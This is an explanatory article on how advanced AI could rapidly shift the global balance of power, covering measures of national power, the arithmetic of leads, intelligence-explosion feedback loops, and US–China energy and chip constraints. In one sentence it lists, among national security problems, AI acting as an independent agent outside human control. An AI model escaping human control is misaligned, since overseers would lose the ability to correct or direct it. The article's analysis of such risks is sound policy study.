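# How advanced AI could rapidly shift the global balance of power

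## What counts as a shift in the balance of power, and what makes it rapid

The balance of power is the distribution of military, economic and technological strength among states. It usually changes slowly, as populations grow, industries move and armies take up new equipment. Artificial intelligence (AI) could change it faster, because software that does the work of scientists, engineers and programmers could add to several kinds of strength at once, and because few countries have the means to build the best of it. According to Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The AI Balance of Power*, in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the linked chips that train and run AI, and China had about 15 percent. Whether such a lead could become power over other states depends partly on what power is and on how much it helps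 to have advanced AI earlier than others.

### Measuring power

*National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021) defines power as a state's relative capability to achieve what it wants in international affairs. A country that doubles its factories and its army gains no advantage over a rival that does the same, and a country can grow richer every year while becoming less powerful relative to its rivals. Power in this sense also depends on a state's aims and opponents, since an army trained for tank battles may do badly against guerrillas. For this reason, Daniels and Chang doubt that a universal measure of power exists. Analysts have proposed dozens, and most perform poorly outside the cases that inspired them.

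Governments and scholars most often compare states' power by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. The main alternative is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* provides for every state from 1816 to 2022. It combines six quantities: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. The compilers calculate a state's share of the world total for each quantity in a given year, then average the six shares. For example, a state with 20 percent of the world's total population, 20 percent of its urban population, 50 percent of its iron and steel production, 25 percent of its energy consumption, and 10 percent each of its military personnel and military spending would score 22.5 percent, with more than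 a third of that score coming from iron and steel.

Large countries tend to score high on both GDP and CINC. In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley argues that these gross figures are misleading and that a better measure would subtract a country's liabilities from its assets. A large population produces a lot, but the country also has to feed, police and defend it, and only what is left can be used abroad. Nobody records that remainder, so Beckley roughly approximates it by multiplying GDP by GDP per person. If two countries have the same GDP, the one with four times as many people scores a quarter as much.

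The measures give sharply different results for China and the United States. Shaw's *The Topography of Geopolitics* dates China's parity with the United States on CINC to 2004, but finds the United States still 4.2 times as strong as China in 2018 on Beckley's net measure. Much of that gap arises because China has more than four times America's population, so even with equal GDP it would score less than a quarter as much. There is some reason to distrust CINC here, because the Soviet Union overtook the United States on that index in the late 1960s and was still ahead when it collapsed.

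But Shaw, an officer in the New Zealand Army, also argues that the net measure does not support Beckley's conclusion that American primacy is secure. Imperial Japan and the Soviet Union had far smaller net resources than the United States, but both were serious rivals because they mobilised what they had and concentrated it on one region. Daniels and Chang cite a similar comparison by the Pentagon strategist Andrew Marshall. In 1938 Japan had about half the population of the United States and a tenth of its national product, yet it built a navy that could challenge the American one. The ratio of two countries' resources, on any of these measures, is a poor guide to which will prevail in a given region.

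New technology makes power even harder to measure. Daniels and Chang describe three effects of a major innovation. It can create new elements of power, as when nuclear weapons made uranium important. It can change the weight of old ones, as when modern navies reduced the protection that an ocean gives. And it can change what states try to get, as when industry offered an alternative to conquest, which had been a main route to wealth. An index based on steel production and troop numbers will therefore tend to miss a change that begins in data centres. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, proposes tracking "National Inference Compute", the rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality. It also proposes estimating how long a government would need to redirect that capacity in an emergency. It is unclear how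 closely either measure would follow power in the older sense. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in governments treating computing as a strategic resource.

### AGI, superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

Three terms recur in arguments about AI and power, and writers do not always use them in the same way. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, the opening essay of a project at the research organisation RAND, defines it more loosely as human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks. The cost condition matters for national power because a system that matches a good engineer but costs more to run than the engineer's salary adds little to a country's supply of engineering.

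Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people across nearly all cognitive work. Segal defines it more strictly, as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every field. AGI could arrive well before superintelligence, and many disputes over how quickly power might shift are about how long that gap would be.

"Decisive strategic advantage" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 term for a lead in technology and other strengths large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from this term and notes that a country might in principle reach the same position through economic growth instead of military superiority. A state could win every war it fought, or produce half of the world's goods, and still not have a decisive strategic advantage. A state could also have one and decline to use it,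 so the absence of world domination in history does not prove that nobody could have achieved it.

### Wonder weapons and systemic shifts

AGI could change the balance of power abruptly through one capability, or more slowly by altering many things. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd drew this distinction in a February 2025 RAND paper, which Mitre summarised for a US Senate subcommittee the following month. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) asks what the government would do if a leading laboratory announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones.

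The first of the five problems is the wonder weapon, a capability that appears suddenly and gives whoever has it first a decisive edge, even if they are first by only a short time. Mitre's example is a system so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's computer defences that a single cyberattack disables the enemy's ability to strike back in kind.

A systemic shift, the second problem, works through the ordinary components of military and national strength. AGI might favour forces that hide or forces that search for them, a few precise weapons or many cheap ones, and central or dispersed command. Mitre argues from the history of military innovation that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it, so the first country to build AGI need not be the one that gains most. Pruet and colleagues similarly write that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic change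 have often shifted the global balance more than particular weapons have. One of their examples is the marine chronometer, a clock made for commercial navigation that let European navies reach places previously safe from them.

The other three problems concern danger more than the distribution of power. AGI might guide people without expertise through making a dangerous weapon. It might act as an independent agent outside human control. The pursuit of AGI might also cause instability, since governments respond to what they believe a rival is about to have, and fear of a coming shift in power has long been a cause of war.

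The two kinds of shift can overlap. For example, sensors may improve many times without making a submarine less safe, until they are good enough to find it. Pruet and colleagues treat how capability grows with resources as one of the main unknowns. At one extreme it rises gradually, and at the other it jumps abruptly. They place "spiky" AI between these extremes, meaning AI that is extraordinary in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity, and unremarkable elsewhere.

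### The arithmetic of a lead

A shift in the balance of power is rapid if it happens faster than other states can respond. Weapons programmes and alliances take years or decades to change, so a pace that would be slow for a software company can be very fast for a navy. Pruet and colleagues give a hypothetical example, which they do not present as a forecast. If AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, each decade after that would bring a century's worth of advances. Before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines was first deployed, the science would be fifty years past what planners had expected by the end of that submarine's service life.

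A simple formula connects speed with advantage. Suppose that two countries follow the same path of steady growth, one of them behind the other. Let D be the doubling time, the period in which output doubles, and let L be the lead time, the period the follower needs to reach the point where the leader stands now. If the leader's output at time t is 2^(t/D), in units of its starting output, the follower's is what the leader's was L years earlier, or 2^((t−L)/D). Dividing one by the other gives the leader's advantage:

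leader's output ÷ follower's output = 2^(L/D)

If two sides grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays constant and depends only on how many doublings one side is ahead. The same lead in years therefore gives a much larger advantage when doublings come quickly.

| Output doubles every | Six-month lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.01 times | 1.05 times |
| 10 years | 1.04 times | 1.15 times |
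| 3 years | 1.12 times | 1.59 times |
| 1 year | 1.41 times | 4 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 256 times |

National output has doubled roughly every thirty years in recent history, according to Forethought. At that pace, a country two years ahead of another has an economy about 5 percent larger, a gap that a good harvest or a bad recession could hide. If output doubled every year, a two-year lead would make the leader's economy four times as large as the other country's.

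The faster rows are conjecture. The one-year row uses Forethought's estimate of how quickly the stock of physical capital might double after AGI, though Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. Pruet and colleagues cite a model from the research group Epoch AI in which AI doubles world productivity in three years if AGI needs a training run only 2,500 times larger than the biggest so far. The three-month row illustrates how steeply the numbers climb.

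The factor of four would come from the delay between one country's switch to faster growth and another's. Suppose two countries have economies of equal size, both doubling every 30 years. If one switches to doubling every year and the other follows two years later, the leader quadruples in those two years while the follower grows by about 5 percent, which leaves the leader 3.8 times as large. The ratio stays there once the follower switches too, because both then grow at the same rate.

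The result depends heavily on the assumptions that growth is steady and the lead time is fixed. If growth keeps accelerating (superexponential growth), the ratio widens over time. A follower can also shorten the lead time by copying or stealing the leader's discoveries. The formula also doesn't convert output into power. By the national product figures for 1938, the United States had a tenfold advantage over Japan, well above the factor of four in the table, yet it still needed more than three and a half years of war to defeat Japan.

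### Two historical yardsticks

Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution is the standard case of a systemic shift. Forethought says Britain's share of world output grew eightfold. The economist Angus Maddison's long-run estimates suggest a smaller rise over the industrial period, from about 3 percent in 1700 to 5 percent in 1820 and 9 percent in 1870. That is a threefold increase in 170 years. His figures show an eightfold increase only if the count starts around 1500, long before the steam engine.

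What the precedent implies for AI depends on whether Britain's increase is taken as eightfold or threefold. Forethought reasons that a similar increase would take the United States from about 25 percent of world output to about 70 percent. Multiplying the present ratio of American output to everyone else's, 25 to 75, by eight gives roughly that result. Multiplying it by three gives only 50 percent of world output.

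Even at its peak, Britain produced less than a tenth of the world's goods. Its influence was much larger than its share of output, partly because its output per person was high and partly because it had ships and weapons that others lacked. By Maddison's estimates, China's economy was about six times the size of Britain's in 1820, yet Britain defeated China in the First Opium War two decades later.

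The American nuclear monopoly is the closest thing on record to a wonder weapon held by one state. The United States tested an atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and used two against Japan that August. The Soviet Union tested its own a little over four years later, on 29 August 1949. The monopoly also coincided with an exceptional American lead in other capabilities. The documentation for peacesciencer's *cow_nmc* notes that the highest CINC score in the data set is that of the United States in 1945.

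The United States did not achieve world domination during its four-year nuclear monopoly. In that time the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, and the communists were winning the civil war in China. The American arsenal was small, with about nine bombs in the middle of 1946 and about fifty by the middle of 1948. Bombers would have had to carry them through defended airspace, and a large Soviet army stood in the middle of Europe. American leaders also had political and moral reasons to hold back. Historians can disagree about which of these restraints mattered most, and therefore about whether the United States lacked a decisive strategic advantage or had one and did not use it. The formula for a lead does not help settle this, because only one side had bombs.

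### Four routes from AI to power

A lead in AI could turn into power through AI research, energy, robotics and weapons, which depend on one another roughly in that order. AI research comes first because better AI can speed up both further AI research and work on the other three. All of that work runs on chips and electricity, so energy supply limits how much AI a country can use, though AI may eventually help raise that limit. Robotics extends the gains from computers to factories, mines and building sites, where machines could also build the power stations and chip plants that more AI would need. Weapons depend on all of these because a new design adds to a country's military strength only after the country has tested it, manufactured it in quantity and supplied it to forces that know how to use it.

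## AI research: how automating it could widen a small lead

AI companies employ researchers and engineers to improve their models. Once AI can do much of that work, each better model will speed up the development of the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case in 1965, arguing that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Even a much milder version would affect the balance of power. Automating AI research would shorten the time AI capability takes to double, so a lead of a few months would mean a larger gap in capability than it does now.

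### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI finds better training algorithms, training data and ways to use a trained model, all on existing chips. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine and transport raw materials and build and run more chip factories.

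Each loop has a delay. Training a new leading model takes about three months, though adjusting an existing one takes much less. Factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but they would need about a year to print as many AI chips as already exist, if Nvidia's recent growth is a guide. Building a new factory takes years. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the work in the same order, starting with software, then chip design, then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can record how their own staff do it. Chip engineers work at other companies, pass on much of their knowledge through apprenticeship, and have to test their ideas in the physical world.

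An earlier loop would probably keep running when a later one began, so three kinds of explosion are plausible. The table gives Davidson and colleagues' estimates for each. "Effective compute" combines the amount of computing power with software efficiency, so halving the operations a program needs for the same result doubles effective compute.

| Loops at work | Longest delay | Odds that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute | Who would hold power |
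|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | Months | About 50% | 10^12 times | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms, mostly American |
| Software and chip technology | Many months | About 75% | 10^18 times | The same owners, plus chip suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| All three | Years | About 90% | 10^23 times | Many industrial countries, including China and the Gulf states |

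The numbers are very rough, as their authors stress, and the odds leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The last column depends less on the exact figures. The explosion that could happen fastest would also involve the fewest participants. If better software alone were enough, one country or even one company could pull far ahead before anyone had built a new factory. If progress also needed more and better chips, the leader would depend on its suppliers, and countries that can build quickly would gain influence.

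### When progress feeds on itself

Replacing human researchers with AI would speed up progress once. For progress to keep accelerating afterwards, each improvement has to make the next one come sooner.

Suppose that AI does all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips. If it finds a way to run its AI researchers on half the computing power, it can run twice as many of them. But the next improvement will usually take more work, because researchers tend to find the easy ones first. Let r be the number of times that efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Each further doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, and twice as many researchers are there to do it:

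time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1, doubling the effort doubles efficiency, and the doublings come at a steady pace. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last, so progress accelerates. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the last, so the initial burst of progress fades.

The available estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Davidson and colleagues cite work by Epoch AI that puts the return between 0.8 and 3.5 in several areas of AI software. They also cite Davidson and Tom Houlden's estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. With a return of 0.4, each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last, while with a return of 3.6 it would take about 40 percent less time. For chips, historical data suggest about five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of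 research inputs, which is why the odds rise once chip technology is included. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Davidson's best guess in March 2025 was that automation would compress three years of AI progress, and possibly as many as ten, into one year.

Correcting for one source of error could lower the estimates of r. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that researchers commonly estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Many algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In recent years companies have used newly discovered algorithms in ever larger runs, so the measured benefit of these algorithms includes the effect of the extra computing power. In a software explosion,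 computing power would stay roughly constant, so algorithms would not get this added benefit.

In an example Davidson gives with invented numbers, a company's 2026 model uses 3 × 10^25 operations to reach a level that its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 to reach, a gain of about 3.3 times. But if the company ran the new algorithms at the 2025 scale, they would be only 2.5 times as efficient as the old ones. Measured as a growth rate, that gain is about a quarter smaller. A correction of that size would lower an estimate of 1.2 to 0.9, from an explosion to a fizzle. Davidson expects the real correction to be small, because companies probably remeasure their algorithms every few months, before their training runs have grown much. Even a modest correction matters, though, because the central estimate is so close to 1, and only the companies have the data to calculate it.

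### Whether scarce computing power would stop the loop

Testing an idea for a better algorithm requires training a model with it, and that takes chips. A company could multiply its automated researchers a thousandfold and still have no more chips for experiments, so most of the new researchers might spend their time waiting for chips.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose that doubling both researchers and experimental computing power produces 1.6 doublings of efficiency, and that each contributes half. Doubling the researchers alone then produces only 0.8, and the software loop fades. Anyone who measured the return while both were growing would have found 1.6 and missed this. Davidson and Houlden's figure of 1.2 is meant to apply to research labour alone, so it already partly allows for this problem, but nobody has observed a laboratory increase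 its research workforce a thousandfold without adding chips.

More efficient algorithms ease the shortage of computing power by reducing how much each experiment needs, and better researchers can choose experiments that teach them more. Researchers can also test ideas on small models, although algorithms that help only at large scale will then look worse than they are.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, offer some evidence about what small experiments can find. They trained small models using different combinations of publicly known model designs and public collections of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 44 times, or slightly less than a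 doubling every year.

The result gives some support to both sides. Patel and Han think new model designs have been valuable mainly because they make larger amounts of computing power usable, a benefit that would matter little if computing power stopped growing. But they also cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find many of the improvements in data simply by trying them. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, millions of times fewer than leading models use, and they caution that careful selection of data may matter less for large models.

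A shortage of computing power would make a sudden explosion in AI progress less likely, but it would not necessarily spread power more evenly. If experiments limit how fast research moves, the side with more chips learns faster, and a rival with equally good ideas will still fall behind.

### How long one turn of the loop takes

In simple models of an intelligence explosion, if r = 1.2 and the first doubling takes three months, infinitely many doublings fit into about 27 months. Hardly anyone believes this would happen, but the equations are a common way to estimate how explosive progress could be.

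Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the result to an unrealistic assumption, that each tiny improvement immediately helps with research. In practice, somebody has to design a better system and train it before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If the generation time is fixed, only a finite number of cycles fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so capability cannot become infinite in that period, however large the improvements are.

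Ord proves that capability can grow without limit by a certain date only if two conditions hold. The generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period, and the improvements must add up to an unlimited total. A 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets both conditions. Suppose digital researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and infinitely many doublings take four years in total. If the generation time shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time has no limit and there is no such date.

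Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI agent may be able to revise the software around it in seconds, but a better method of pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. The fastest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better and would soon run out of gains. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while, and Ord suggests that it would go through phases:

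- Human researchers drive progress at a steady exponential rate.
- AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls, and the growth rate rises.
- The generation time reaches its minimum, and growth continues at a much faster exponential rate.
- Capability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

If a rival follows the same path some months behind, the gap widens while the leader's growth rate is rising, stays constant once both are growing at the new rate, and closes when the leader levels off. The leader could level off far below the limits of intelligence itself because of a lack of training data, the kind of chip in use, or the limits of neural networks.

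Even a one-time speed-up would matter. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed the same, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old speed.

Ord also shows that measurements over a short period cannot establish whether an explosion is under way, because that depends on returns over the entire process, and strong returns now can weaken later. If a government saw a rival's progress speed up for several months, it would have some evidence of an explosion but not proof.

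### The case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) disputes the idea that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad's main objection is that the growth assumptions behind this idea lack support. Growth would have to keep accelerating over a very long period, but most research gets harder as it goes on. Even the steady improvement of computer chips has needed more and more researchers and money. Anyone who expects AI research to be an exception therefore needs strong evidence, not just a plausible story about self-improvement.

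The return r would have to stay above 1 for about 40 doublings for the explosion to reach the limit that Davidson and colleagues suggest, a trillionfold improvement in software. Past data cover far fewer doublings, and r might not stay that high. If it began at 1.2 and dropped well below 1 after six doublings, software would have become 64 times as efficient before the explosion ended.

Thorstad's argument is strong against the claim that superintelligence must follow once AI can improve itself, but weaker against the claim that a leader could gain a large temporary advantage, since that needs only a few fast doublings.

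How fast progress looks depends on the scale, so the slow progress on some measures that others cite against the optimists is poor evidence that returns are weak. Chess programs, for instance, have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo, the rating system chess players use. Ord points out that Elo is logarithmic, so the same improvement is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

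Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI research may be automated but denies that AI in a data centre cut off from the world could then master everything else. Reed argues that AI becomes good at what it can practise, and that AI companies have practice material for only a few kinds of work.

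Programming is unusual because the internet contains the work itself, as code, while for most other jobs it contains descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. More efficient learning does not help if the relevant data do not exist. Simulation is no substitute either, because researchers inside a data centre often could not tell a real success from a good test score. Even in programming, according to Reed, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known benchmark. Some information also exists only after customers, voters or enemies react. Reed doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's war effort.

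If Reed is right, progress after automation would come from using AI widely and learning from the results. Countries with large industries, and armies with recent combat experience, would have data that the leading laboratory needed. Reed admits that the claim about missing data is partly a guess. The argument also leaves out fields in which a computer can check the answer, such as programming, mathematics and finding security flaws. Ord similarly suggests that, even with unlimited effective compute, AI might stop improving where there is no clear way to score its output. An intelligence explosion limited to fields with checkable answers could still produce the sort of cyber weapon that Mitre described.

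### A six-month lead as a window

If AI capability doubles every 12 months, a developer with a six-month lead has systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes them 64 (2^6) times as capable.

When growth accelerates, a fixed lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability. If r is again 1.2 and the first doubling takes three months, the leader is about four times as capable as the follower after six months, when the follower is about to start. After 19 months, the leader is more than 20 times as capable, although the follower is still six months behind.

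But growth will level off at some point. Suppose the leader's capability has been doubling every year. When the leader automates its research, its capability doubles every month for a year and then stops growing. The follower does the same six months later. The table sets the leader's starting capability at 1.

| Months after the leader automates | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
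| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 8 | 0.8 | 9.5 times |
| 6 | 64 | 1 | 64 times |
| 12 | 4,096 | 64 | 64 times |
| 15 | 4,096 | 512 | 8 times |
| 18 | 4,096 | 4,096 | None |

The leader is more than ten times ahead for just under a year, and after a year and a half it has no lead. Copying or theft would close the gap sooner. A lower ceiling on growth would also make the gap smaller. If growth stopped after three months, the leader would never be ten times ahead.

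Intelligence and power do not grow in proportion to effective compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a thousandfold increase in effective compute has recently produced a jump in capability as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's earlier models. On that scale, a 64-fold advantage is worth about three-fifths of a jump. The leader could also use the extra effective compute to run many more copies of its AI at once, which might matter more for a task such as searching software for flaws.

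How much a leader can do with a temporary software advantage depends on what follows it. Davidson and colleagues describe a "bumpy" scenario in which software improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, so further progress depends on chips and factories. At one doubling a month, a thousandfold improvement takes ten months. A rival six months behind would catch up in month 16, probably before the leader could finish a chip factory begun in the first month. In their "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold, and the resulting technology shortens the delays in making chips. Growth driven by chips could then begin before software growth had visibly slowed, and the follower might never catch up.

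### How much of the work AI does by late 2026

AI already plays a large part in AI engineering. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls the role of AI coding agents "crucial" and describes arguable early signs of a self-reinforcing process. It cites PostTrainBench, a 2026 benchmark by Ben Rank and colleagues that tests whether AI agents can carry out post-training, the stage that turns a model that merely predicts text into a useful assistant. Latent Space reported that at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the model the automated AI research intern he had wanted. An intern works under supervision, so he stopped short of claiming that AI can run the research alone.

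Outsiders have trouble measuring the change. The best-known measure is the time horizon, from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that an AI agent can complete at a given success rate. But Ord notes that METR's tasks go up to only 16 hours of human work, and METR does not use them to estimate longer horizons. The tasks are also routine professional computer work, so even a very long horizon would not show that a model could choose a good research question. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Ord suggests that governments could also require companies to report their generation times, which would bear more directly on the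 risk of an explosion.

OpenAI has released the pretraining loss of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, measured on its own code, and the figures show a sharp acceleration. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any post-training, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast, though the second line covers less than a year. The drop could reflect larger training runs, better data or better algorithms, and how much of it came from AI systems doing research cannot be determined from the curve alone.

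Much of the recent progress also doesn't show up in pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly equal loss but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026). For models that anyone can download, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that capability at a constant pretraining loss has risen about half as fast as the best models' overall capability. A software loop therefore has more to improve than pretraining, although reinforcement learning also uses a lot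 of computing power.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the best available at the time, and outsiders have typically overestimated the figure. This makes a software explosion more plausible, because it shows that better algorithms can greatly improve capabilities without ever larger training runs. But progress may still depend on chips, because a company may use far more computing power to find a good algorithm than to train the final model with it. Kaplan still describes computing power as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

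## Energy and chips: what limits AI now, and what AI could add to energy supply

Computing power depends on chips and the electricity to run them, and the two leading AI powers face different shortages. American companies control most of the world's AI chips but struggle to connect new data centres to the grid. China adds power stations faster than any other country but can neither make nor buy enough advanced chips. AI might also increase the energy supply by improving batteries, reactors, solar cells and grid management. Much cheaper energy would help countries that import fuel and hurt those that depend on exporting it, but power plants and factories take years to build, even if AI designs them quickly.

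### From the power station to usable AI work

Electricity reaches an AI chip through a long chain. A power station generates it, transmission lines carry it across the country, and transformers lower its voltage for the data centre, which has to cool the chips as well as power them. A shortage at one point leaves equipment idle at the others:

chips running = the smaller of (chips available) and (power available ÷ power per chip)

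Extra power helps a site only if it has more chips than it can already run. A site with 100,000 chips and enough power for 30,000 would gain from more power or from chips that did more work per watt, but not from more of the same chips. A site's useful output also depends on how fast its chips are, how much of their time they spend waiting for data, and how efficient the software is.

Data centres still use a small part of the world's electricity, about 1.7 percent in 2025. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, puts their consumption that year at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) and projects about 950 TWh in 2030. World consumption in 2025 was 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026). AI's part of data centre demand is growing much faster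 than the rest. Enlit World (2026) reports that demand from AI-focused data centres rose 50 percent in 2025, even though the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year.

Supply bottlenecks limit AI more than a lack of money does. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025, even with tightening bottlenecks* forecasts a 75 percent increase in 2026. Yet the agency has barely changed its projection for 2030. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) attributes this to bottlenecks in the supply of gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory chips and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit.

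### American power and Chinese chips

*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 10,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, about 2.4 times as much as the United States. That year, China added more than three times France's entire generating capacity of about 150 gigawatts (GW). The United States added about 53 GW, according to the US Energy Information Administration.

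| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated in 2025 | About 4,400 TWh | 10,600 TWh |
| Generating capacity added in 2025 | About 53 GW | More than 450 GW |
| Share of world AI computing power | About 70% | About 10% |
| Scarcest link | Grid connections and equipment | Advanced chips, especially their memory |

China plans to add another 1,500 GW of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, two-thirds of it renewable. Wind and solar plants usually produce far less than their maximum. But even if the renewable plants averaged 20 percent of their capacity and the others 40 percent, the new plants would produce about 3,500 TWh a year. That is more than seven times the growth the IEA expects in data-centre consumption worldwide by 2030. Homes, factories and electric cars will use most of it, but a shortage of electricity is unlikely to stop China from running the AI chips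 it has.

In the United States, a new data centre may have to wait for power. Yew and Wen cite IEA estimates that transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies and that waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years. The country doesn't make enough transformers and imports some from China. OpenAI, which would benefit from faster permits, warns of an "electron gap". Some companies avoid the wait by installing gas turbines beside the data centre, but turbines are also scarce.

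In China, the shortage is of chips. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei, the country's main designer of AI chips, has shelved the worldwide launch of its chips because Chinese demand exceeds supply. Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI laboratories, cannot buy the computing power it needs.

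One cause is a lack of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026, and expects the gap to narrow to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine times over the same period. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output of computing power would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, think Huawei will improve substantially by 2030 but is unlikely to catch up, mainly because of American export controls.

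The Gulf states have capital, gas, sunshine and land, but they need American permission to import the best chips. Abu Dhabi plans a 5 GW data-centre campus, which would use about thirty times as much power as Huawei's Horinger site does now. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips each. Each chip has about 2.5 times the performance of Nvidia's older H100, so each company's full allocation would provide roughly as much computing power as Horinger. Washington can therefore control how fast AI grows in the Gulf, however much electricity the region has.

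Estimates of the American lead over China in computing power range from 5:1 to 9:1. Segal's figures for May 2025 give 5:1. Colin Kahl estimates in Foreign Affairs that American firms control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10 percent, a ratio of about 7:1. Dan Wang also puts the ratio at 7:1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at 9:1.

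Estimates may differ partly because some count chips by where they are and others by who uses them. In 2026, Chinese companies rent computing power abroad equal to about 1 million H100 chips, and this could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Rented chips run on other countries' electricity, and Chinese companies could lose access to them if the US tightened its rules.

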